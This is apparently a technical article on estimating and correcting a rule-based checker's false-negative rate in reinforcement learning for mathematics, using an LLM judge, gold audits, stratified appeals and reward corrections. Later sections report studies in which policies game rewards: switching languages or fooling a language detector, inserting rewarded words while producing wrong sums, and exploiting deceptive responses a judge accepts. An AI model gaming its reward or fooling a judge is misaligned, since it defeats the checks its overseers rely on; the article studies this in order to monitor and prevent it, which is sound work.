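Critics object that selective retesting can remove apparent errors from the new test's count but cannot find errors that the new test shares with the established method. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* finds that the bias usually makes the new test look more accurate than it is, and that its size and direction depend predictably on the accuracy of the tests involved.

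That last finding makes appeals workable. A team that knows s and f can calculate the bias and remove it with the Rogan–Gladen correction. The critics' objection applies in full when a team uses the same verdicts to grade its own reward system. If it counts every overturn as a recovered correct answer, the checker and judge together seem to have no false positives, because nobody has checked the overturned responses.

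#### Estimating without any gold labels

A third line of work tries to do without a definitive test. Walter and Irwig note that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined gold standard. They warn against assuming that one observer, such as a senior clinician, is always right, because this biases the error rates estimated for the other observers; treating the judge as infallible makes the same assumption.

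Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two imperfect tests can be enough to estimate the error rates of both. The method requires running both tests on the same individuals from two populations with different disease prevalence. Each individual gets one of four combinations of results. The shares of the four combinations add up to one, so each population provides three independent numbers. Two populations provide six, which equals the number of unknowns: the sensitivity and false-positive rate of each test, and the prevalence in each population.

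For a checker and a judge, the two populations could be easy and hard problems. The judge would have to examine some accepted responses as well as rejected ones. The method assumes that both tests have the same accuracy in every population and that their errors are independent once the true state is known (*Diagnosing diagnostic tests*, 2005).

Neither assumption is safe here. Judges make more mistakes on hard problems, so their accuracy differs between the two populations. Their errors also tend to coincide with the checker's, since unusual notation can cause both to fail. A correct answer that both reject looks like a wrong answer in the data. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, found that two tests that share mistakes appear more accurate than they are, and that the bias in their apparent false-positive rates grows when the condition is rare. For a checker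 and a judge, the method would probably give a false-negative rate that is too low, and its output would not reveal the problem. The method is useful as a rough comparison but cannot replace labels.

### Measuring the judge with a gold audit

A gold audit measures s and f directly. People, or another method the team trusts, label a sample of responses, and the team compares the labels with the judge's verdicts. The sample has to come from responses the checker rejected, because s is the share of correct answers in that group that the judge accepts. A judge might accept 95% of all correct answers but only 60% of those the checker rejected, because the rejected ones have the strangest forms.

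#### How many labels

When the policy is weak, most rejections are right, so a random sample of them provides much more information about f than about s. In the example with 20% correct responses, 1,000 labelled rejections would include about 976 that were right and only 24 that were wrong. This imbalance does limited harm because f affects the estimate more than s does. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to language-model judges, proposes choosing the split between the two kinds of label adaptively to make the final confidence interval as short as possible.

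Measuring f precisely takes many labels. If the true f is 0.15, a 95% interval of ±2 percentage points requires about 1,200 rightly rejected responses, and an interval of ±1 point requires about 4,900. In the 20% example, an uncertainty of ±2 points in f means the corrected estimate could be anywhere from zero to 0.19.

The same labels are more informative if the team ignores the judge and counts how many of the rejected answers were actually correct. With about 900 randomly chosen rejections, the team could estimate π to within one percentage point of its true value of 2.4%, which would put the false-negative rate between roughly 0.06 and 0.14. Correcting the judge's estimate is worthwhile only because the judge's measured error rates can be reused at later updates, while a direct count applies only to the moment it was made. That advantage disappears if the judge's accuracy shifts as the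 policy changes.

Even careful labels contain some errors, which have the same effect as a small f. If the labellers mistakenly mark 1% of the rightly rejected responses as correct, a direct count in this example gives a false-negative rate of 0.13 instead of 0.10. It is therefore worth having a second person check every rejection that the first labeller would overturn, since there are few of them and they determine the result.

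#### Putting an interval on the corrected rate

Uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from both the appeals and the audit, so an interval that accounts only for the appeals will be too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a complete procedure from a different task, in which a language model decided whether pairs of comments from reviewers of scientific papers were similar. In the audit, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs, a sensitivity of 0.871, and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, which makes f about 0.032.

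To get an interval, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times. Each time, they drew 82 papers at random with replacement, pooled the pairs from those papers and computed a new positive rate. They also drew new values of sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions based on the audit, then applied the correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. Where the positive rate was below 0.032, they set the corrected estimate to zero.

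In training, a team would draw whole problems with replacement instead of papers, since responses to the same problem tend to fail together. This method understates the uncertainty if the audit finds no false acceptances, because every simulated value of f is then also zero and the interval wrongly assumes the judge never makes that error. With no errors among n labels, f could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% level. Small counts are nearly as uncertain. For example, 3 errors in 94 labels are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 9%.

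#### Prediction-powered inference

A newer approach, prediction-powered inference, corrects the judge's average without estimating s and f separately. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) writes the general form, which in the notation used here is

estimate of π = gold share + λ × (overturn rate among all appeals − overturn rate among the labelled appeals)

The gold share is the share of labelled appeals that were actually correct, and λ is the weight on the correction. Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen appeals and find 5 correct responses, or 2.5%, while the judge overturned 17.5% of those 200 and 16.7% of all appeals. The difference of 0.8 percentage points suggests that the labelled sample happened to contain slightly too many correct-looking responses. With λ = 1, subtracting this difference lowers the estimate from 2.5% to 1.7%.

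The judge's verdicts help more when they match the truth more closely. In the 20% example, with far more appeals than labels, the best λ is about 0.12 and reduces the variance by only 8% compared with using the labels alone. Setting λ to 1 would make the variance more than five times as large. In the 80% example, the best λ is about 0.63 and reduces the variance by 44%. The judge therefore adds little information when the policy is weak, whichever correction the team chooses.

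*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) evaluated nine statistical tests corrected in this way, using about 3.68 million simulated trials with biased and noisy judges. The false-positive rate stayed at its intended level, while the same tests on uncorrected judge scores produced false positives. The accompanying software, evalstats, does not report judge statistics with fewer than 15 labels, partly because Eyre and Madras found that the method can do worse than ordinary statistics when there are very few labels. That minimum is for general evaluation work. If only 2.4% of rejections are correct, a sample of 15 labeled rejections will usually include no correct ones.

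*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares prediction-powered inference with the Rogan–Gladen estimator. During training, the main difference between them is which labels they can use. Prediction-powered inference needs labels from a random sample of the appeals it is correcting, so a running estimate requires new labels as training proceeds. The Rogan–Gladen correction can use an older audit, or one with equal numbers of correct and wrong responses, as long as s and f still apply. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that using a single calibration for several models can bias the comparison between them if the judge errs differently on each. A policy early and late in training may differ as much as two models do, so values of s and f measured early may not apply later.

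If a team can give only a range for the judge's error rates, the simplest approach is to compute the corrected rate at both ends of the range for f. In the worked example, a range of 0.13 to 0.17 gives a corrected rate between 0 and 0.19 for the weak policy and between 0.09 and 0.11 for the strong one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds limits on the error rates into a maximum-likelihood estimate.

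#### A labelled calibration split

El Mansouri and colleagues measure the reward model's error rates directly before training, without using appeals. They set aside 20% of the training problems, leave half of the correct answers unchanged and corrupt the other half by changing numbers or, for code, inserting bugs. The reward model then scores all of them. The share of correct answers it rejects estimates the false-negative rate, and the share of corrupted answers it accepts estimates the false-positive rate. The two classes are balanced, and nobody has to label the answers because the researchers know which ones they corrupted.

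They also derive how many examples are enough. Their target is Youden's J, 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. To estimate it with a relative error of at most δ, except with probability η, each class needs at least

n = 2 ln(4/η) / (δ²J²)

examples. GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, has 7,473 training examples, so a fifth of it supplies 747 per class. At 95% confidence, the bound guarantees J to within 0.108. For AceMath-7B-RM, with a J of 0.59, that is a relative error of up to 18.4%, and for the other mathematics reward model it is 23.5%. Guaranteeing 10% for AceMath-7B-RM would take about 2,500 examples per class, or two thirds of the dataset.

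The bound is conservative because it holds for any error rates. With AceMath-7B-RM's measured rates, a normal approximation gives an uncertainty in J of about 0.036, a third of the guaranteed figure. The same formula applies to an audit of the judge, with s − f in place of J. But it limits only the error in s − f, and the worked example is sensitive to f itself, so a team should also compute a separate interval for f.

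It is harder to tell how well the corrupted answers represent real mistakes. The judge may spot a changed digit in a good solution more easily than a plausible wrong answer from the policy, or less easily if it mainly reacts to messy reasoning. Having people label a modest sample of the policy's own rejected responses would show whether the rates carry over.

### Checks that need fewer human labels

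#### Appealing some acceptances

Sending a few accepted responses to the judge tests both the judge and the assumption that the checker makes no false positives. In mathematics nearly every accepted response is correct, so when the judge rejects one, the judge is probably wrong. In Cai and colleagues' data, every response that the checker accepted was correct. The judge rejected 81 correct responses, and the checker had also rejected at most 52 of them, so the judge must have rejected at least 29 correct responses that the checker accepted.

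The resulting figure is the judge's sensitivity for answers in familiar forms. It probably overstates s, since appealed answers come in less familiar forms. If even this figure is low, the judge is unsuitable. The check does not measure f, so it cannot replace an audit of the rejections. When the judge disputes an acceptance, a person should decide the case before the team counts it as a false positive. Otherwise, the team will repeat the mistake of discrepant analysis in the other direction.

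If people label only responses that the checker or the judge accepted, they save a great deal of work but never see the correct answers that both rejected. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited*, studies the medical version of this problem, in which only people with at least one positive result get the confirmatory test. Labeling a small random sample of the responses that both rejected makes it possible to estimate how many of them are correct.

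#### Several judges

One way to lower f is to require several judges to agree. If three judges each have s = 0.85 and f = 0.15 and make independent mistakes, all three will wrongly overturn a correct rejection only 0.3% of the time. Together they will catch only 61% of the real false negatives, but the lower f more than makes up for this. In the 20% example, the uncorrected estimate falls from 0.43 to 0.08.

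That calculation assumes the judges err independently, but real judges' errors are far from independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges are worth only about two independent votes. Under the usual formula for equally correlated votes, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44. If three judges always made the same mistakes, requiring unanimity would leave f at 0.15. Multiplying the individual error rates can therefore make a panel look far more accurate than it is, so the audit has to measure the error rates of the panel's joint verdict, as it would for a single judge.

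*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that keeping every judge on a panel and using a labelled split to convert their combined votes into a calibrated probability usually worked better than dropping the weaker judges. Even the strongest selection method did not improve on the full panel. A weak judge can still add information if its mistakes differ from the others'. The study concerns comparisons between model outputs, where positive and negative cases are presumably more balanced than among rejected answers, so a panel for appeals would need its own test.

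#### Rewrites known to be equivalent

Xin audited checkers with rewritten answers whose verdicts were already known, so the audit needed neither a judge nor human labels. Xin defined 43 transformations in 14 categories. Results that depend on a checker's claimed scope, such as whether it covers units or text around the answer, do not count as errors. Deciding that scope takes judgement, so Xin published the scope assigned to each checker for others to contest.

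The audit runs on ordinary processors and shows which kinds of answer cause the rejections. For Math-Verify with its default LaTeX setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. Repairing that part of the checker would take fewer resources than estimating its effect throughout training.

For the errors that remain, a team can combine Xin's rates with a count of how often its own policy uses each answer format. With the same setting, the checker rejected 37.2% of whitespace and punctuation rewrites, 37.5% of rewrites in set notation and none of 2,062 unreduced fractions. If 10% of the policy's correct answers had such whitespace or punctuation and 2% used set notation, these would add about 4.5 percentage points to the false-negative rate. The confidence intervals for the individual rates are narrow (36.5% to 38.0% for the first), but they cover only sampling error, not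 the chance that the policy's stray punctuation differs from Xin's.

The same rewrites can test the judge. Equivalent rewrites that the checker rejects are the kind of answer that appeals are meant to recover, so the share of them that the judge accepts estimates s. The share of meaning-changing rewrites that it accepts estimates f, but less reliably, because the result depends heavily on which wrong answers the test includes. For example, the checker that accepted 10,001 for 10,000 rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was smaller. A judge may have similar blind spots, and an average over rewrites will reflect them only if the test includes those cases.

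## Error rates that differ between answers and change during training

A checker's false-negative rate is an average over all correct answers, and the rate can differ widely between kinds of answer. A checker with a rate of 13% may reject about one correct answer in eight in every format, or it may rarely reject correct answers except in one format, where it rejects nearly half. Random appeals estimate the 13% correctly in both cases, but training with the two checkers changes the policy in different ways. The average also changes as the policy changes, and so do the judge's error rates.

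### Some kinds of answer fail far more often

Xin's *Where the Verifier Fails* reports results separately for each kind of rewritten answer, and the checkers differ in which kinds they reject most. A checker that strips formatting and compares text rejected 35.1% of the rewrites involving square roots and 25.4% of those involving fractions and decimals, but only 4.4% of those with altered whitespace or punctuation. Math-Verify with its LaTeX setting rejected 0.2% of the square root rewrites and 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites. Switching from one checker to the other therefore changes which correct answers a training run wrongly rejects, as well as how many.

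Ranking the types of rewrite by number of failures gives a different order from ranking them by failure rate. The text-comparing checker handled whitespace and punctuation changes well, but they caused half of its failures because the audit contained 15,704 of them and only 404 rewrites with square roots. If a policy often answers in square roots, someone using the failure counts to decide what to repair would choose the wrong category.

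These rates come from constructed answers, but Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, used real ones, sampling eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for each of 24,998 mathematics problems. People labelled 5,556 of the responses as correct or not. A text comparison that ignores spacing and LaTeX variants agreed with the labels on 96.0% of intervals and tuples but on only 60.3% of answers with a unit in words. A numerical checker correctly judged every answer with a unit, among those it could process, but only 75.0% of answers that ended in a period. Xin oversampled responses on which the checkers disagreed, so the figures show how much the categories differ, not how often each checker errs overall.

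The overall error was much smaller. Exact text matching accepted 24.7% of all responses, and the most tolerant of the four rule-based checkers accepted 26.3%. If everything the tolerant checker accepted was correct, exact matching rejected about 6% of those correct answers. A checker can therefore have a modest average error rate and still be wrong 40% of the time on some categories of answer, as long as the policy seldom writes such answers.

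### What the average hides

Cai and colleagues tested their corrections under uneven noise by simulating a checker that rejects 5% of correct answers in low-risk formats and 45% in high-risk formats, such as decimals. The table applies those two rates to 1,000 hypothetical responses, half of them correct, and assumes no false positives.

| Format | Responses | Truly correct | Accepted | Wrongly rejected | Rightly rejected | Share of rejections that are wrong | False-negative rate |
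|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 800 | 400 | 380 | 20 | 400 | 4.8% | 5% |
| High-risk | 200 | 100 | 55 | 45 | 100 | 31.0% | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 435 | 65 | 500 | 11.5% | 13% |

The high-risk format accounts for a fifth of the correct answers but more than two thirds of the false negatives. No format has a false-negative rate near 13%.

Differences in the false-negative rate between answer formats affect any correction that uses a single rate. The forward correction gives an accepted response a weight equal to the estimated rate, and a rejected response a weight equal to that rate minus one. The correction is designed to make the average weight of a correct response zero, but that average equals the estimated rate minus the true rate for the response's format. With an estimate of 0.13, correct answers receive an average weight of +0.08 in the low-risk format and −0.32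 in the high-risk format.

The weights for the two formats differ by 0.40 whatever single rate the software uses, because changing that rate shifts both weights equally. Even an accurate average leaves a penalty for writing in the high-risk format. Cai and colleagues describe this leftover bias as a covariance term. Both weights would reach zero only if the software used a separate rate for each format.

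The average also doesn't show how often the checker rejects every correct response to a problem. Suppose four of the eight responses to a problem are correct and all four give the same decimal. If the checker rejected each one independently with a probability of 13%, it would reject all four in about 0.03% of cases. At the 45% rate for decimals, it would reject all four in about 4% of cases. But a rule-based checker gives identical answers the same verdict, so if it rejects 45% of correct decimal answers, it rejects all four 45% of the time.

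### Errors that cluster within a group

Xin measured this clustering on the 24,998 groups with the intraclass correlation. This is 0 when errors within a group are no more alike than errors in different groups, and 1 when every response in a group has the same outcome. The correlation was 0.530 (95% interval 0.500 to 0.560), so eight responses from one group give about as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent responses.

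The correlation was near zero for answers with a unit written in words and 0.09 for answers with trailing whitespace. It was 0.47 for fractions, 0.66 for intervals and tuples, and 0.69 for square roots. A likely reason is that the problem determines whether the answer is a square root, whereas a stray newline can appear in one response and not another. The most frequent errors in an audit may therefore do less damage than rarer ones that reject every correct response to the same problem.

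Xin acknowledges that the figure of 0.53 may partly reflect difficulty, since hard problems can have high error rates throughout and easy ones low rates. A more basic problem is that Xin computed it from the rule-based verdicts rather than the human labels. Verdicts alone don't show whether a rejected answer was actually wrong, and a policy's answers to one problem tend to be right or wrong together, so the figure may overstate how strongly the checker's errors cluster. A partial run with a larger model gave 0.657, but that model was also compressed to lower numerical precision, so the cause of the increase is unclear.

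Sending only a small fraction of rejected responses to the judge avoids most of the increase in variance caused by correlation within a group. If the checker rejects all eight responses in a group and the judge reviews them all, a correlation of 0.53 makes the variance of the overturn rate 4.7 times as large as it would be with independent responses. If each rejection is appealed with a probability of 10%, an appealed response has on average only 0.7 other appealed responses in its group, and the variance is about 1.4 times as large. Sampling fewer appeals does not reduce the damage to training, because the update uses all eight rewards regardless of how many the judge reviews.

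### Estimating and appealing by stratum

A stratum is a set of responses that the software can identify without knowing whether they are correct, such as all answers in one format, from one dataset or to problems of one difficulty level. For stratum h, let A be the number of accepted responses, R the number of rejections, and π the estimated share of those rejections that are wrong, after correcting for the judge's errors. Then

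Fₕ = Rₕπₕ

ρ₁,ₕ = Fₕ / (Aₕ + Fₕ)

overall ρ₁ = ΣFₕ / Σ(Aₕ + Fₕ)

where F is the estimated number of false negatives. In the example, F is 20 and 45, and the overall rate is 65/500, or 13%. Simply averaging the two rates would give 25%, because it ignores how many correct answers each format has.

Problems must be grouped by difficulty using measurements made before training or on other responses, because the checker's errors affect how many of the current responses it accepts. Among problems with no accepted responses, any correct response is a false negative, so the false-negative rate is 100% by construction.

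The team also has to decide how to divide a limited number of appeals. The overall estimate has the smallest variance when the number of appeals in each stratum is proportional to

Rₕ √(mₕ(1 − mₕ)) / (sₕ − fₕ)

where m is the overturn rate and s and f are the judge's sensitivity and false-acceptance rate in that stratum. Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation. It sends more appeals where there are many rejections and where the verdicts are hard to predict. The next table divides 60 appeals between the two formats, assuming a perfect judge and independent responses. The standard errors are in percentage points.

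| How the 60 appeals are divided | Low-risk appeals | High-risk appeals | Error of overall rate | Error of low-risk rate | Error of high-risk rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to rejections | 45 | 15 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 9.5 |
| Neyman allocation | 34 | 26 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Equally | 30 | 30 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 6.7 |

Dividing the sample carefully among the strata barely improves the estimate of the overall rate, but it considerably improves the estimate of the high-risk rate. An equal split gives the best estimate of the high-risk rate and makes the overall estimate almost no worse. Since the purpose of strata is to learn the separate rates, an equal split is a sensible default when there are only two or three strata.

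With a mediocre judge (s = 0.85 and f = 0.15 in both formats), Neyman allocation assigns 42 appeals to the low-risk format and 18 to the high-risk one, because mistaken overturns now add noise to the estimate for the low-risk format, which has more rejections. The standard error of the overall rate rises to about 7.5 points. If s and f also differ between formats, each stratum needs its own gold labels, and this requirement usually limits the number of strata more than the number of appeals does.

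If appeals are divided unequally among strata, each stratum has its own appeal probability, and the software must divide each stratum's count by that probability. With about 50 appeals in a batch, 14 categories would get only three or four each, which is too few, so a few broad strata with a moving average for each are more practical. Every stratum should also keep a minimum number of appeals, even if it has had no overturns so far. Otherwise the software would not detect that the policy had started to write answers in that stratum that the checker cannot read.

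### Hard problems and the judge

Problem difficulty affects the judge as well as the checker. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions to problems, including 2,347 in mathematics, without a reference answer. They defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. The judges recognized correct solutions less reliably as problems became harder, but their ability to catch wrong solutions had no consistent relation to difficulty.

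The judge often wrongly rejected answers because it solved the problem itself and compared its answer with the one it was grading. In the hard set, 39.1% of the wrong rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. More capable judges helped little. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy (averaged over correct and wrong solutions) levelled off at around 65%.

Gupta and Joshi report that these judges reject 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest, so s is about 0.51 and 0.99, respectively. If a team used a single pooled value of 0.85 and the judge made no mistaken overturns, the team's estimate would be 60% of the true number of false negatives on the hardest problems and 117% on the easiest.

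A reference answer should reduce the effect of problem difficulty on the judge's error rate, although hard problems tend to have more complicated answers to compare. The figures from Zhou and colleagues are therefore a reason to measure s separately for hard problems, but not an estimate of its value.

### How both error rates drift

#### The policy learns what the checker accepts

Rejections make a format less likely, so the policy gradually produces fewer answers in formats the checker cannot read. In the two-format example, if the high-risk format falls from 20% of correct answers to 2%, the false-negative rate falls from 13% to 5.8%, even though the checker has not changed. An estimate from the start of training would then be more than twice the true rate, and a moving average would lag behind the fall.

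Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) observed such a fall directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models to add several decimal numbers, a task with an exact checker, and deliberately added errors to the checker's verdicts so that they could track the true error rates at every step. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. The probability of a systematic error also depends on the question or on other features of the response, so the policy can learn to avoid or trigger it.

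In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. The false-negative rate started close to 100% and fell quickly. The Qwen model lowered it by switching to Chinese, while OLMo learned to fool the language detector. A falling false-negative rate shows that the policy has found a way past the checker, but its answers may not have become clearer.

The policy can only avoid errors that its own choices affect. If the checker rejects every answer to certain problems, for example because the reference answer is wrong, changing the format doesn't help and the policy learns nothing from those problems. As training removes the avoidable false negatives, a growing share of those that remain will be of this kind.

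Letting the judge overturn the checker's rejections weakens the pressure on the policy to change format. If the judge is perfect and reviews every rejection, correct answers in the high-risk format lose no reward, so training does not push the policy away from that format. The checker's own false-negative rate can then stay high even though the final rewards are accurate. If the judge reviews only a tenth of rejections, most of the pressure remains.

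#### The judge meets different wrong answers

The judge stays the same during training, but the responses it reads change. Zhou and colleagues found that wrong solutions from stronger models were much harder to detect. The detection rates mentioned earlier, for one 72-billion-parameter judge, were 68% for wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 17% for those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models made visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models made an early error and then reasoned consistently from it.

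In the notation for judges, f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. The comparison was between different models rather than stages of one training run, and the judges read whole solutions. A persuasive argument cannot mislead a judge that sees only the final answer and a reference. Even so, the change is large enough that it is unsafe to assume f stays constant while a policy improves.

An outdated audit can cancel the benefit of correcting for judge error. Suppose the policy now gets 80% of responses right, the checker still rejects 10% of correct ones, and s is 0.85. If f has risen from 0.15 to 0.40 since the audit, the judge overturns 53% of appeals. Correcting with the old f gives an estimated false-negative rate of 17%, the same as with no correction.

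### When the policy learns to fool the judge

Drift becomes much more harmful when fooling the judge earns a reward. Outcomes differed widely in the results from Egashira and colleagues. The table gives the share of new problems each model solved on a single attempt after training.

| Error added to the exact checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
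| Rejects correct answers that use a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a word typical of sound working | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a word typical of failed working | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and rejections that the policy could avoid mostly slowed learning, although OLMo had not fully caught up by the end when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Wrong acceptances that the policy could trigger did far more harm. With the 10% tolerance, the checker accepted nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, so almost all responses earned the same reward and learning stalled. In the last row, the policy learned to write working that contained the rewarded word but produced wrong sums, and it lost its initial ability.

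The error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. Accepting near misses only above or only below the true value halved the tolerated range and reduced the checker's errors at the start, but the final results were worse. When a behaviour triggered wrong acceptances, how often the policy already showed it and whether it usually accompanied correct answers also mattered. A low average f in an audit is therefore weak protection if the few wrong answers that the judge accepts share a feature the policy can reproduce.

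Lyu and colleagues tested whether a team can predict which weakness a policy will exploit. They defined the exposure of each type of empty or deceptive response as the rate at which the starting policy produced it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy in 36 runs, each with one of seven judges as the only source of reward. Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the type with the highest exposure. In only 6 did it first exploit the type that the judge accepted most often.

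All the exploitation was on hard problems, where a wrong response that the judge accepted had an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. Appeals are also most valuable on hard problems.

Lyu and colleagues made exploitation more likely than it would normally be by planting the deceptive responses in the policy's earlier training data. They did this because the original policy produced only 19 such responses in 174,760. Without planting, the policy did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. When planted responses made up just 3% to 3.8% of the earlier training data, the policy exploited the judge in all six runs.

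#### Overturning rewards or feeding an average

When the judge's verdicts overturn the checker's rewards, a deceptive response earns a reward only if it is sent to the judge and the judge accepts it. If responses are appealed with probability q, its chance of earning a reward is q times the judge's acceptance rate for that kind of response. Training makes the response more common if this chance is higher than the chance for the policy's other responses to the same problem.

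Suppose the judge accepts a certain kind of deceptive, wrong response 90% of the time, and the policy solves 17% of hard problems, as in the study by Lyu and colleagues. If every response the checker rejects goes to the judge, the deceptive response is rewarded 90% of the time, far more often than an attempt to solve the problem. If only a tenth go to the judge, it is rewarded 9% of the time, so training discourages it on a typical hard problem but still favors it on problems the policy solves less than 9% of the time.

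The result mentioned earlier, in which a policy did not exploit a faulty reward that appeared half the time, supports the same conclusion. Egashira and colleagues found this when they tested the error in the last row of the table. When that error occurred 80% of the time, it still delayed learning but no longer caused a full collapse. For the errors that only stalled learning, a lower probability reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

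When the judge's verdicts are used only to compute an average, no individual response gains from fooling the judge. The policy may still produce more wrong answers that the judge accepts, because the policy's mistakes become subtler. The estimate then rises for every response. This distortion is worth correcting, although it does not select for deception. In the example of the outdated audit, the estimate rises from 0.10 to 0.17, which changes the forward weight of a rejected response from −0.90 to −0.83.

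This difference is the strongest reason to keep the judge's verdicts out of the rewards if the team cannot label responses during training. It also means a judge that is safe for estimation may be unsafe for overturning rewards, even with the same s and f.

### What to monitor

The overturn rate by stratum is available at no extra cost, but it rises naturally as the policy improves, because more of the remaining rejections are wrong. It needs a comparison with the rate that unchanged error rates would produce. If the checker accepts a share a of the responses in a stratum, the expected values are

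π = ρ₁a / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − a))

m = f + π(s − f)

With 72% of responses accepted, ρ₁ = 0.10, s = 0.85 and f = 0.15, the expected overturn rate is 35%. An observed rate of 53% would show that something has changed. If the rate rises in only one format, the policy has probably begun to write answers in that format that the checker cannot parse. If it rises in all formats at once, the judge is the more likely cause.

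In runs where the judge can overturn rewards, the rule-based checker's acceptance rate gives another warning sign that is easy to track. In mathematics, nearly everything the checker accepts is correct, so this rate is a conservative measure of progress that the judge cannot inflate. If total reward rises while the checker accepts fewer responses, the policy may be learning to satisfy the judge instead of solving problems. A change of format can produce the same pattern, so someone has to read a sample of the overturned responses to tell which it is.

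Gold audits have to use current responses, because the judge and the old responses don't change and repeating an old audit would give nearly the same result. A modest sample is enough to detect a large shift. If f was 0.15, a fresh sample of 100 rightly rejected responses should contain about 15 mistaken overturns. An alarm set at 23 or more would go off about 2% of the time if f had not changed, and about 95% of the time if f had doubled. Labelling extra overturned responses helps the team find a new exploit early, particularly if many of the responses resemble one another, but the team must weight these extra labels correctly when it recalculates f.

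A second judge can review some of the same appeals between audits. Its verdicts should not affect the rewards or the estimate, so that the policy gets no benefit from fooling it. Falling agreement between the judges is a reason to hold the next audit sooner. Stable agreement is less informative, since two judges can make the same mistakes. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter judge both missed more wrong solutions when the solutions came from stronger models, which narrowed the gap between the judges.

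Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested the forward or backward correction against false positives that a policy can exploit, so the thresholds for suspending a correction are a matter of judgement. Reasonable conditions include:

- The latest audit cannot rule out that f is as high as s, in which case the verdicts carry no usable information.
- The corrected share of wrong rejections is negative or above 100% in several successive estimates.
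- Total reward and the checker's own acceptance rate move in opposite directions, and labels confirm that many overturned responses are wrong.
- A stratum has too few recent appeals for its own rate, in which case the team can use the pooled rate there and leave the rest of the correction running.

If the verdicts only feed an average, the team can return to the last audited rate, or to uncorrected rewards, while it labels a new sample. If the verdicts overturn rewards, the team should stop the overturns immediately, because each update makes the deceptive responses more common. Occasional trusted rewards may not be enough to reverse the damage. Egashira and colleagues had to use the exact checker at every second step to prevent a collapse, although using it at every tenth step remedied most of the stalled runs. Blocking only the known exploit is not enough either. When Lyu and colleagues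 did this in two runs, the policy exploited a different weakness only 10 and 20 steps later than it had exploited the original one. It is safer to restore a version of the policy from before the exploit spread and to change the judge before resuming appeals.

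## Using the estimated rate in the policy update

Cai and colleagues propose two ways to use the estimated false-negative rate in training. The backward correction changes the reward, and the forward correction changes the weight of each response in the update. Both have short proofs, but the same algebra shows that the estimate can affect training only slightly.

### The update and the noise model

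For each sampled response, let g be the gradient of its log-probability, the direction that makes the response more likely. The software multiplies each g by a coefficient and averages the results. Let c be the true reward, 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. With c as the coefficient, the expected update is E[cg], the gradient of the policy's accuracy. This true gradient is the direction training should follow.

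The proofs also use the fact that g averages to zero. The probabilities π of all possible responses add up to 1, so

E[g] = Σ π ∇log π = ∇ Σ π = 0

The software sees only the checker's reward r. The noise model treats the checker's errors as random, so the expected reward is ρ₀ for a wrong response and 1 − ρ₁ for a correct one, or

E[r | c] = ρ₀ + Jc, where J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁

J is Youden's J. It is positive if the checker accepts correct responses more often than wrong ones.

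The proofs also need conditional independence, which means that among equally correct responses, the checker's mistakes must be unrelated to anything else about the response. Cai and colleagues state this assumption and a second one, that both error rates are the same for every problem and response.

### The two corrections

The backward correction solves the equation above for the true reward:

r̂ = (r − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

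The expected value of r̂ is (ρ₀ + Jc − ρ₀) / J = c. Under conditional independence, E[r̂g] therefore equals E[cg], the true gradient. With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A correct response gets 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and a wrong one gets 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.

The backward correction needs both error rates, and its denominator can become very small. If ρ₀ = 0.4 and ρ₁ = 0.5, the software divides by 0.1, so a small error in either rate greatly changes the corrected reward.

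The forward correction needs only ρ₁. It replaces the coefficient with a weight w, which is ρ₁ for an accepted response and ρ₁ − 1 for a rejected one. The expected weight of a correct response is

(1 − ρ₁)ρ₁ + ρ₁(ρ₁ − 1) = 0

and the expected weight of a wrong response is

ρ₀ρ₁ + (1 − ρ₀)(ρ₁ − 1) = −J

On average, then, only wrong responses contribute to the update. Under conditional independence, and because E[g] = 0,

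E[wg] = −J E[(1 − c)g] = J E[cg]

The expected update points in the direction of the true gradient and is J times as long. The false-positive rate, ρ₀, affects only the update's length, so the software does not need an estimate of ρ₀.

### When errors depend on the response

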